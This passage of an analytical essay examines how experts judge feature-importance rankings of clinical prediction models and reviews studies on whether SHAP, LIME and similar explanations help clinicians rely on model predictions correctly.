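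The experts reached a consensus, but they started from lists a language model had written and left about 90% of the criteria unchanged. Either the lists were good or the experts tended to accept what they were given. The consensus may therefore overstate how far they would have agreed if each had written a list from scratch. Havaldar and colleagues allow for disagreement by making the criteria replaceable, so the same explanation can score differently under another expert's list.

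The finding is a good reason not to assume that an accurate model's feature ranking will also look right to experts, so researchers have to measure agreement with experts separately. It doesn't show that accurate models rely on features experts would reject. A language model's written explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so a poor score could reflect a bad account of good reasoning. Importance scores are calculated from the model itself and have different weaknesses.

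### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a model's ranking contradicts an expert's, the ranking may be unfaithful to the model. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, point out that developers can check for this without asking experts, by testing whether changing the top-ranked features changes the prediction and whether the ranking stays the same when the method runs again.

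Stradiotti and colleagues also propose a program that withholds a prediction and passes the case to a person when the explanation is likely to be unfaithful, unstable or implausible. This may protect users from bad explanations. But a developer who never looks at the implausible ones will miss the mismatches that could reveal a fault in the model.

If the ranking is faithful, the developer can next check whether it answers the expert's question. Rongali and colleagues found negative correlations between physicians' ratings and the network's scores for features ranked across the whole population, of −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory tests. They think this is because many severe diseases are rare. Suppose a disease adds 40 percentage points to a patient's risk but affects one patient in 200. Averaged over everyone, it adds 0.2 points. A mild abnormality that adds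 2 points in half of all patients averages 1 point, so it ranks higher. To test this explanation, the developer can recalculate the scores using only patients who have the disease. If the disease then ranks where the physicians put it, neither ranking was wrong, because the physicians rated its effect on patients who have it and the network's scores averaged its effect over everyone.

Correlated features can cause a mismatch even when the question is the same. The oncologists considered distant spread of the cancer highly relevant, but the decision trees did not use it. They did use the cancer's overall stage, which may have provided the same information, since stage IV means that the cancer has spread to distant organs. The developer can score the related features as a group, or remove one and retrain the model. If accuracy barely changes and the other feature's score rises, the importance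 had been split between the two.

Leaked information is a more serious fault. A feature leaks if its value depends on what the model is supposed to predict, or on events after the moment of prediction. The oncologists rated three such features highly relevant to prescribing chemotherapy, including whether the treatment had worked. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues removed them from the main set of features because a doctor choosing a treatment can't yet know its result. A model that relied on them would have matched the experts well. For faults like this, the Bayesian example's 0.3 chance that a flawed model matches the experts is too low. If flawed models match as often as sound ones, a match leaves the hospital's confidence unchanged at 80%.

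The childhood-pneumonia model may have a less obvious leak. Its two most important features were the minimum pulse rate and maximum temperature recorded within 24 hours of admission and before any transfer to intensive care. Transferred children had a higher minimum pulse (a median of 136 beats per minute against 104) and, oddly, a lower maximum temperature (37.6°C against 38.4°C). Serious illness can explain the faster pulse, but a transfer also ends measurement early, which leaves less time to record a low pulse or a high temperature.

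The same timing could explain why only 0.4% of the transferred children had tested positive for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, compared with 5.9% of the others. Some may have left for intensive care before their results came back. The researchers could test this by recalculating every feature for all the children using only data from the first hour after admission. If the model's accuracy fell sharply, it had been relying partly on how long each child stayed on the ward.

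A stand-in variable is available in time but predicts the outcome only because it accompanies something else. Rongali and colleagues found that their network gave high risk scores to patients with a prescription for a scopolamine patch. Doctors prescribe the patch to dying patients to reduce secretions in the airways, so it indicates palliative care. Researchers can test for a stand-in by recording the suspected real factor and comparing patients who are alike in that respect. If patients in palliative care die equally often with and without the patch, and so do other patients, the patch is a stand-in. The model would then do worse at a hospital that used another drug for the same purpose, and it would mostly flag deaths that doctors already expected.

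Treatment can hide a real danger, as it did for patients with asthma. The paediatricians considered immunodeficiency and solid tumours major risk factors, but both had very low importance in the pneumonia model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors treat these children early, so fewer of them need intensive care. The conditions may also have scored low because they are rare, since the ranking covered all the children. The first step is again to check the scores among children who have the condition. If those are also low, researchers could compare children who received early treatment with similarly ill children who didn't, or look at records from before the hospital began treating them early. A higher risk without early treatment would mean the paediatricians were right about the danger and the model had correctly learned what usually happens in the hospital.

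If none of these causes applies, the expert may be wrong. This may be true of the nurses who seemed to give temperature too much weight. Researchers can find out by comparing the expert's weights and the model's with the outcomes of new patients. In physician 4's case, they could check whether patients with encephalopathy die more often than otherwise similar patients. The other four physicians' opinions are also evidence, but all four may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks.

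The model may also have found something that experts don't know, and the T wave in left bundle branch block is a possible example. In one of the 12 ECG leads, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 96% of the patients had one that was inverted or began with a downward part. But the shape of the T wave has a correlation of −0.82 with the duration of the QRS complex, which the textbook uses. Mehari and colleagues add that textbooks may give sufficient conditions for a diagnosis rather than list every change, so cardiologists may know about the T wave without needing it.

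The ranking also depends on the task. When the models had to tell the three disorders apart as well as recognise healthy people, the five most common top features for left bundle branch block all changed. The slope of the ST segment, the stretch just before the T wave, replaced the T wave's shape. To establish the T wave as a new diagnostic sign, researchers would have to show that it still identifies the disorder among patients whose QRS complexes are equally wide, and then repeat the result at other hospitals.

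## Whether showing importance rankings helps clinicians rely on a model correctly

Developers usually display an importance ranking in the hope that clinicians will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Most studies have instead measured whether clinicians like the ranking or say it makes them trust the model more, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether they rely on the model correctly.

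### Liking a ranking, trusting the model and relying on it

A nurse might like a chart of importance rankings because she can read it in two seconds, and still ignore the alert. A doctor might say that the chart makes him trust the software, but trust it just as much when its prediction is wrong. To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to observe what clinicians do with both right and wrong predictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that clinicians may accept bad advice, or reject good advice because it came from an algorithm.

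Even an improvement in decisions doesn't prove that a ranking helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose that clinicians disagree with a model about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, so that one side is right each time. The table gives the number of correct final decisions with a model that is right about 60 of these patients, and with one that is right about 40:

| What clinicians do | Model right about 60 | Model right about 40 |
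|---|---|---|
| See only the prediction and follow it half the time | 50 | 50 |
| See a ranking and follow 80% of predictions, right or wrong | 56 | 44 |
| See a ranking and follow 80% of right predictions but only 20% of wrong ones | 80 | 80 |

Clinicians who follow 80% of predictions whether the model is good or bad have only become more willing to defer. They do better with the good model and worse with the bad one. Researchers who test only a good model could mistake this deference for insight. They also need a comparison group that sees the predictions without the rankings. Otherwise they may credit the rankings with an improvement that came from the predictions.

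### What clinicians say about the charts

Clinicians mostly say they like importance charts. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP values increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 on seven questions. The paper warns against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. The same caution applies to the cardiologists' answers, because they rated reports but didn't have to catch a wrong prediction.

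The cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also strongly supported SHAP charts. They praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most called the charts intuitive, though several first needed a brief explanation of the labels and units.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice*, from fields including surgery, oncology and general practice. The study compared SHAP scores with a short set of weighted rules and with counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to a patient's data that would change the prediction. Most interviewees preferred the SHAP scores because they could take them in at a glance, although two said their familiarity with this kind of chart might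 have biased them.

The simplicity also made some interviewees suspicious. One asked, "is it really then that simple?" Another found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". Three of the eight said that trust comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. So some clinicians may like importance scores without thinking that trust should depend on them.

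A chart can also be readable but useless to the person reading it. In interviews, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany discussed a tool for detecting cachexia, a potentially fatal wasting syndrome, in people with lung cancer. They looked at a SHAP chart for an imaginary patient, in which the features were measurements of organs, muscle and fat from medical scans. Seven said they were familiar with all of these features and five with some, but several knew little more than the names.

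Before they saw the chart, seven of the 13 had called an explanation essential. Only two of the 13, both specialists in nuclear medicine, said they could use the chart to judge whether a prediction was valid. Ten said they could not, including an oncologist and a respiratory specialist. Broadly, the ranking was usable for people who interpret scans but not for those who treat the patients. An oncologist with no opinion on how much the size of a hip muscle should matter has nothing to compare the model's ranking with.

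### Feeling that one understands a chart

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested whether people understand importance scores as well as they think they do. After exclusions, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictional patients with symptoms that could indicate cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. Each description came with an estimate of the patient's cancer risk from an algorithm called QCancer, and an explanation of the estimate.

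Every participant saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two others, they saw scores from a simpler method called Occlusion-1, either as a chart or as text. Occlusion-1 sets only one feature to its baseline value and measures how much the predicted risk changes.

One of the fictional patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer predicts a risk of 31.9% for her. The baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke. Without the difficulty swallowing, the patient's predicted risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points, to about 1%. If she were 40, it would fall by 28.7 points.

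The six contributions in her explanation add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk. The sum is this high because her risk factors strengthen one another. Removing any one of them also removes much of the effect of the others, and Occlusion-1 counts that shared effect each time, whereas SHAP divides it among the factors. Anyone who read the Occlusion-1 figures as shares of her risk would be badly misled.

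Rago and colleagues asked participants to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, so someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from odds, the results imply that a typical medical student was right about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. For the public, the figures were about 32% and 24%. Only the medical students' 39% was reliably better than guessing.

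The participants thought they understood the SHAP charts better than they did. On a scale from 0 to 10, the medical students rated their understanding at 6.2 on average, and the public rated theirs at 5.6. They could read the charts in a basic sense, since 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients. But most didn't know what the feature's score measured.

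Both groups trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations slightly more than the SHAP charts, by about 0.4 points out of 10. Rago and colleagues tried to find out whether the content or the format was responsible, but the results were unclear. Among the public, only the text version of Occlusion-1 was clearly trusted more than the SHAP chart, whereas among the students only the Occlusion-1 chart was. Reported understanding was more consistent, with both groups feeling they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, by 0.7 or 0.8 points. The experiment couldn't fully separate content from format because it had no text version of SHAP.

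Extra trust that comes only from an explanation's wording is unwarranted. But these were self-reported ratings, and nobody had to decide whether to refer a patient, so we can't tell from them whether either explanation would lead to better decisions.

### Two explanations of the same correct alert

The 2026 Australian study *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* is closer to the situation on the ward. It interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care. Eleven had used decision-support software, but none of it was driven by AI.

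They looked at a prototype that had correctly predicted the deterioration of two patients. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the alert. For one patient, the vital sign that set off the alarm was the first method's top factor, but the second method's list didn't include it. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

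The discrepancies didn't trouble most participants. One senior doctor could think of many cases in which different evidence "allowed us to reach the same conclusion". Six of the 14 valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff could work out for themselves what was wrong with the patient.

This is a reasonable attitude to an alert, since its main purpose is to get someone to the bedside. Twelve participants described explanations as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else the staff know. They might have worried more if the conflicting explanations had been for a recommended treatment. One doctor would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose.

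Twelve participants also said, in different ways, that they trust a tool more when it fits their own reasoning. That seems inconsistent with their calm about the conflicting lists, but they may have cared more about agreeing with the prediction than with the factors behind it. According to the paper, contradictions undermine trust particularly when clinicians disagree with the prediction itself. The counts record only how many people raised a point at least once, so the eight who didn't mention putting predictions above explanations may not have disagreed with doing so.

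The study's main limitation is that every prediction was correct. The interviews suggest that a flawed explanation often wouldn't lead clinicians to reject a correct prediction, but the study can't show whether clinicians would recognise a false alarm or whether an explanation would help with a patient the model had missed. If the software displays rankings only with its alerts, staff get no ranking for a missed patient.

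The paper concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians are new to a tool and less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, and 11 participants said their trust would depend on repeated use and results. But each person gave a single interview of 45 to 60 minutes about a prototype, so the study didn't track anyone's trust over time.

### Clinicians' decisions before and after seeing a model

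Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to examine models that predict heart attacks from synthetic patient records. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops and a pilot study.

In the workshops, regulators found global rankings useful for comparing models. A random forest ranked age first, while logistic regression and a neural network ranked a history of angina or heart attack first. The regulators wanted clinicians to help judge whether such features made sense. They were less interested in explanations of single predictions. The clinicians wanted those explanations, but found that the LIME charts took too long to interpret in a busy hospital.

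A sensible explanation may not reveal that a prediction is wrong. In one case, the neural network was 97% confident that a patient was at high risk of a heart attack, but the patient's record showed no heart attack. The explanation attributed the prediction to age over 75, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease, a past stroke and high body weight. These are all risk factors, so a clinician checking for absurd features would have found nothing wrong.

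In the pilot, eight other clinicians assessed ten patients. The network had classified eight of these patients correctly. The clinicians first made their own diagnosis and named the features that had influenced them most. They then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and a LIME chart, and could change their minds.

At first, the majority of clinicians was right about all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. The majority disagreed with the network about six patients, and the network was right about four of them. After seeing the output, the clinicians switched to the network's answer in five of these six cases, including one where the network was wrong. By these counts, the majority went from six correct diagnoses to nine, one more than the network alone.

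That is encouraging, but the clinicians had only two chances to resist a wrong prediction, and they resisted one. The pilot also had no group that saw predictions without charts, so the clinicians might have made the same changes after seeing only the prediction and the 97% beside it. As the regulators pointed out, some patients recorded as low-risk may have had heart attacks after the records ended, so the clinicians' original diagnoses may have been better than they looked.

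All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident, especially when the explanations and predictions matched what they knew. Alattal and colleagues report that regulators saw the one harmful change as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

### Comparing explanations with predictions alone

In a study that Rago and colleagues summarise, GPs who saw QCancer's risk estimates became more or less inclined to refer the patient in 26% of cases. They reversed their decision in only 3% of cases, but the changed decisions fitted clinical guidelines better. In a follow-up, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart showing how much each feature had contributed to the estimate. The chart did not increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice.

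In a test of intensive-care doctors' prescribing decisions, Nagendran and colleagues found no benefit from a feature explanation over the prediction alone. How well the doctors said they understood the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their decisions. Wysocki and colleagues found that users of a COVID-19 risk model could easily interpret its feature charts but had no evidence that the charts increased trust or satisfaction. Lee and colleagues, however, found that both trust and accuracy improved with explanations that health care professionals could interact with.

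These results are more relevant to importance rankings than favourable ratings are. They don't prove that rankings never help, because a study can miss a small effect and a badly designed chart can hide useful information. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports that a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues also found mixed effects on clinicians' trust. Clear and clinically relevant explanations sometimes increased trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it. But in the review, as in most of this research, more trust isn't necessarily better.

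*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the model is wrong. Hospital clinicians each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using descriptions that included chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Clinicians saw no predictions for the first two patients, which gave a baseline, and saw predictions for the next six.

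Some predictions came from standard models and some from models with a systematic bias. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce that loss. The 4.4-point gain can't be attributed to the explanations alone, because the baseline included neither predictions nor explanations. Overall, the results look more like clinicians deferring to the model, as in the invented example, than like clinicians telling good predictions from bad.

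University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that some of the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which an expert might have been expected to catch. Doctors could presumably agree that weak bones are a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, but the explanations still didn't help them recover their accuracy. This counts against the argument that experts need only agree on what is absurd.

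The experiment doesn't settle whether importance rankings help clinicians, because its explanations were images. A clinician has to work out that a highlighted patch of an X-ray means the model is responding to bone density. A list with "bone density" at the top would make the fault more obvious, and clinicians might reject the prediction more often, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

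Persuasive explanations can also do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* notes that a convincing explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust, which some researchers call the "white box paradox". *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* says that good explanations may partly offset the trust a system loses by being unreliable. That might help a company keep its customers, but it would make doctors' trust less warranted.

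### Trusting a model because it agrees

Some of this may happen because people accept explanations that match what they already believe. If so, two experts who rank features differently will trust the same model to different degrees, regardless of its accuracy.

Suppose the deterioration software is right in 70 of every 100 alerts. It ranks the features as the nurse does, so she accepts 90% of its alerts, while the doctor, who thinks it overrates age, accepts 60%. If neither can tell right alerts from wrong ones, then out of every 100 alerts she accepts 63 right and 27 wrong, and he accepts 42 right and 18 wrong. For both of them, 70% of the accepted alerts are right, the same as for all alerts. If the hospital installed a worse model with the same ranking, right in only 40 of every 100 alerts, the nurse would still accept 90% of its alerts.

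The nurse and the doctor might then argue about whether the software is trustworthy when they actually disagree about how much age and lactate matter. One junior doctor in the Australian study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" within clinical teams, because people will trust data in black and white over a colleague's intuition. The nurse could win an argument with the doctor simply because the software's ranking matches hers.

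Comparing the ranking with their own expectations can sometimes help doctors catch a wrong prediction. If someone mistypes a lactate result, lactate might move to the top of the ranking, and the doctor might notice that this doesn't fit the patient. As with a match for the model as a whole, how useful the comparison is depends on whether mismatches are more common when the model is wrong.

Much of what clinicians say supports the matching explanation. The 12 Australian participants linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning, and the pilot clinicians became more confident when the explanations agreed with their knowledge. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric app partly because they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. But an app that never surprises doctors will rarely correct them. Röber and colleagues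 warn that simple explanations may encourage confirmation bias when they fit a user's expectations. They also suggest that experienced users may dismiss a simple explanation because they can't believe it.

Still, these are mostly people's accounts of their own trust, and such accounts can be wrong. The Plymouth GPs said they used many cues that had no detectable effect on their prescribing. Clinicians may be equally mistaken about how an explanation affects them.

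The evidence on behaviour is less clear. In the MHRA pilot, five of the eight clinicians treated an 84-year-old's past stroke as an important reason to diagnose high risk. The network correctly predicted low risk, mainly because the patient had no history of angina, atrial fibrillation or diabetes. For two other low-risk patients, six clinicians pointed to slightly raised cholesterol and erectile dysfunction, while the network's explanation emphasised the absence of angina. The clinicians' reasons differed from the network's in all three cases, yet the reported changes imply that they adopted its answer.

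The harmful change followed the same pattern. Most clinicians had correctly judged a patient to be at high risk, and four of them cited diabetes, erectile dysfunction and slight excess weight. The network predicted low risk because the patient had no angina, atrial fibrillation or kidney disease. The clinicians adopted its wrong answer even though its reasons differed from theirs.

A third pattern fits the matching explanation better but doesn't prove it. Three clinicians wrongly judged another patient to be at high risk because of age and kidney disease. The network made the same mistake and rated the same two features as important. These clinicians would have seen a chart that matched their reasoning and had no reason to reconsider.

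Jabbour and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the matching explanation. If clinicians reliably rejected predictions whose explanations conflicted with their own reasoning, the irrelevant features in the biased models should have led them to reject those models' predictions. Perhaps the clinicians deferred to the prediction without looking closely at the explanation, or didn't understand what the highlighted areas meant.

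The experiments that found no effect of feature charts are harder to interpret. If a chart makes the nurse rely on the model more and the doctor rely on it less, the average can show no effect even though both people's decisions changed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask each clinician for a ranking beforehand and analyse cases where it matched the chart separately from cases where it didn't. The MHRA pilot recorded which features mattered most to each clinician, but with eight people and ten patients it was too small for such an analysis.

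A better experiment would show clinicians both right and wrong predictions, some with rankings that match their own and some with rankings that contradict them. A comparison group would see the predictions alone. If clinicians accepted more predictions when the rankings matched their own, even wrong predictions, there would be much stronger support for the idea that matching rankings make them trust the model. If they accepted more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones than the comparison group, the rankings would be helping them rely on the model correctly.

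*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* uses part of this design. Doctors chose insulin doses first without help, then after seeing an AI system's recommended dose, and finally after also seeing an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers made the explanation false by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the doctors. This separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommended dose.

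However, experts checked the false explanations to make sure that none resembled a plausible but rare case, so a doctor could reject them just for looking odd. To test whether doctors can detect an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible, researchers would have to include some.
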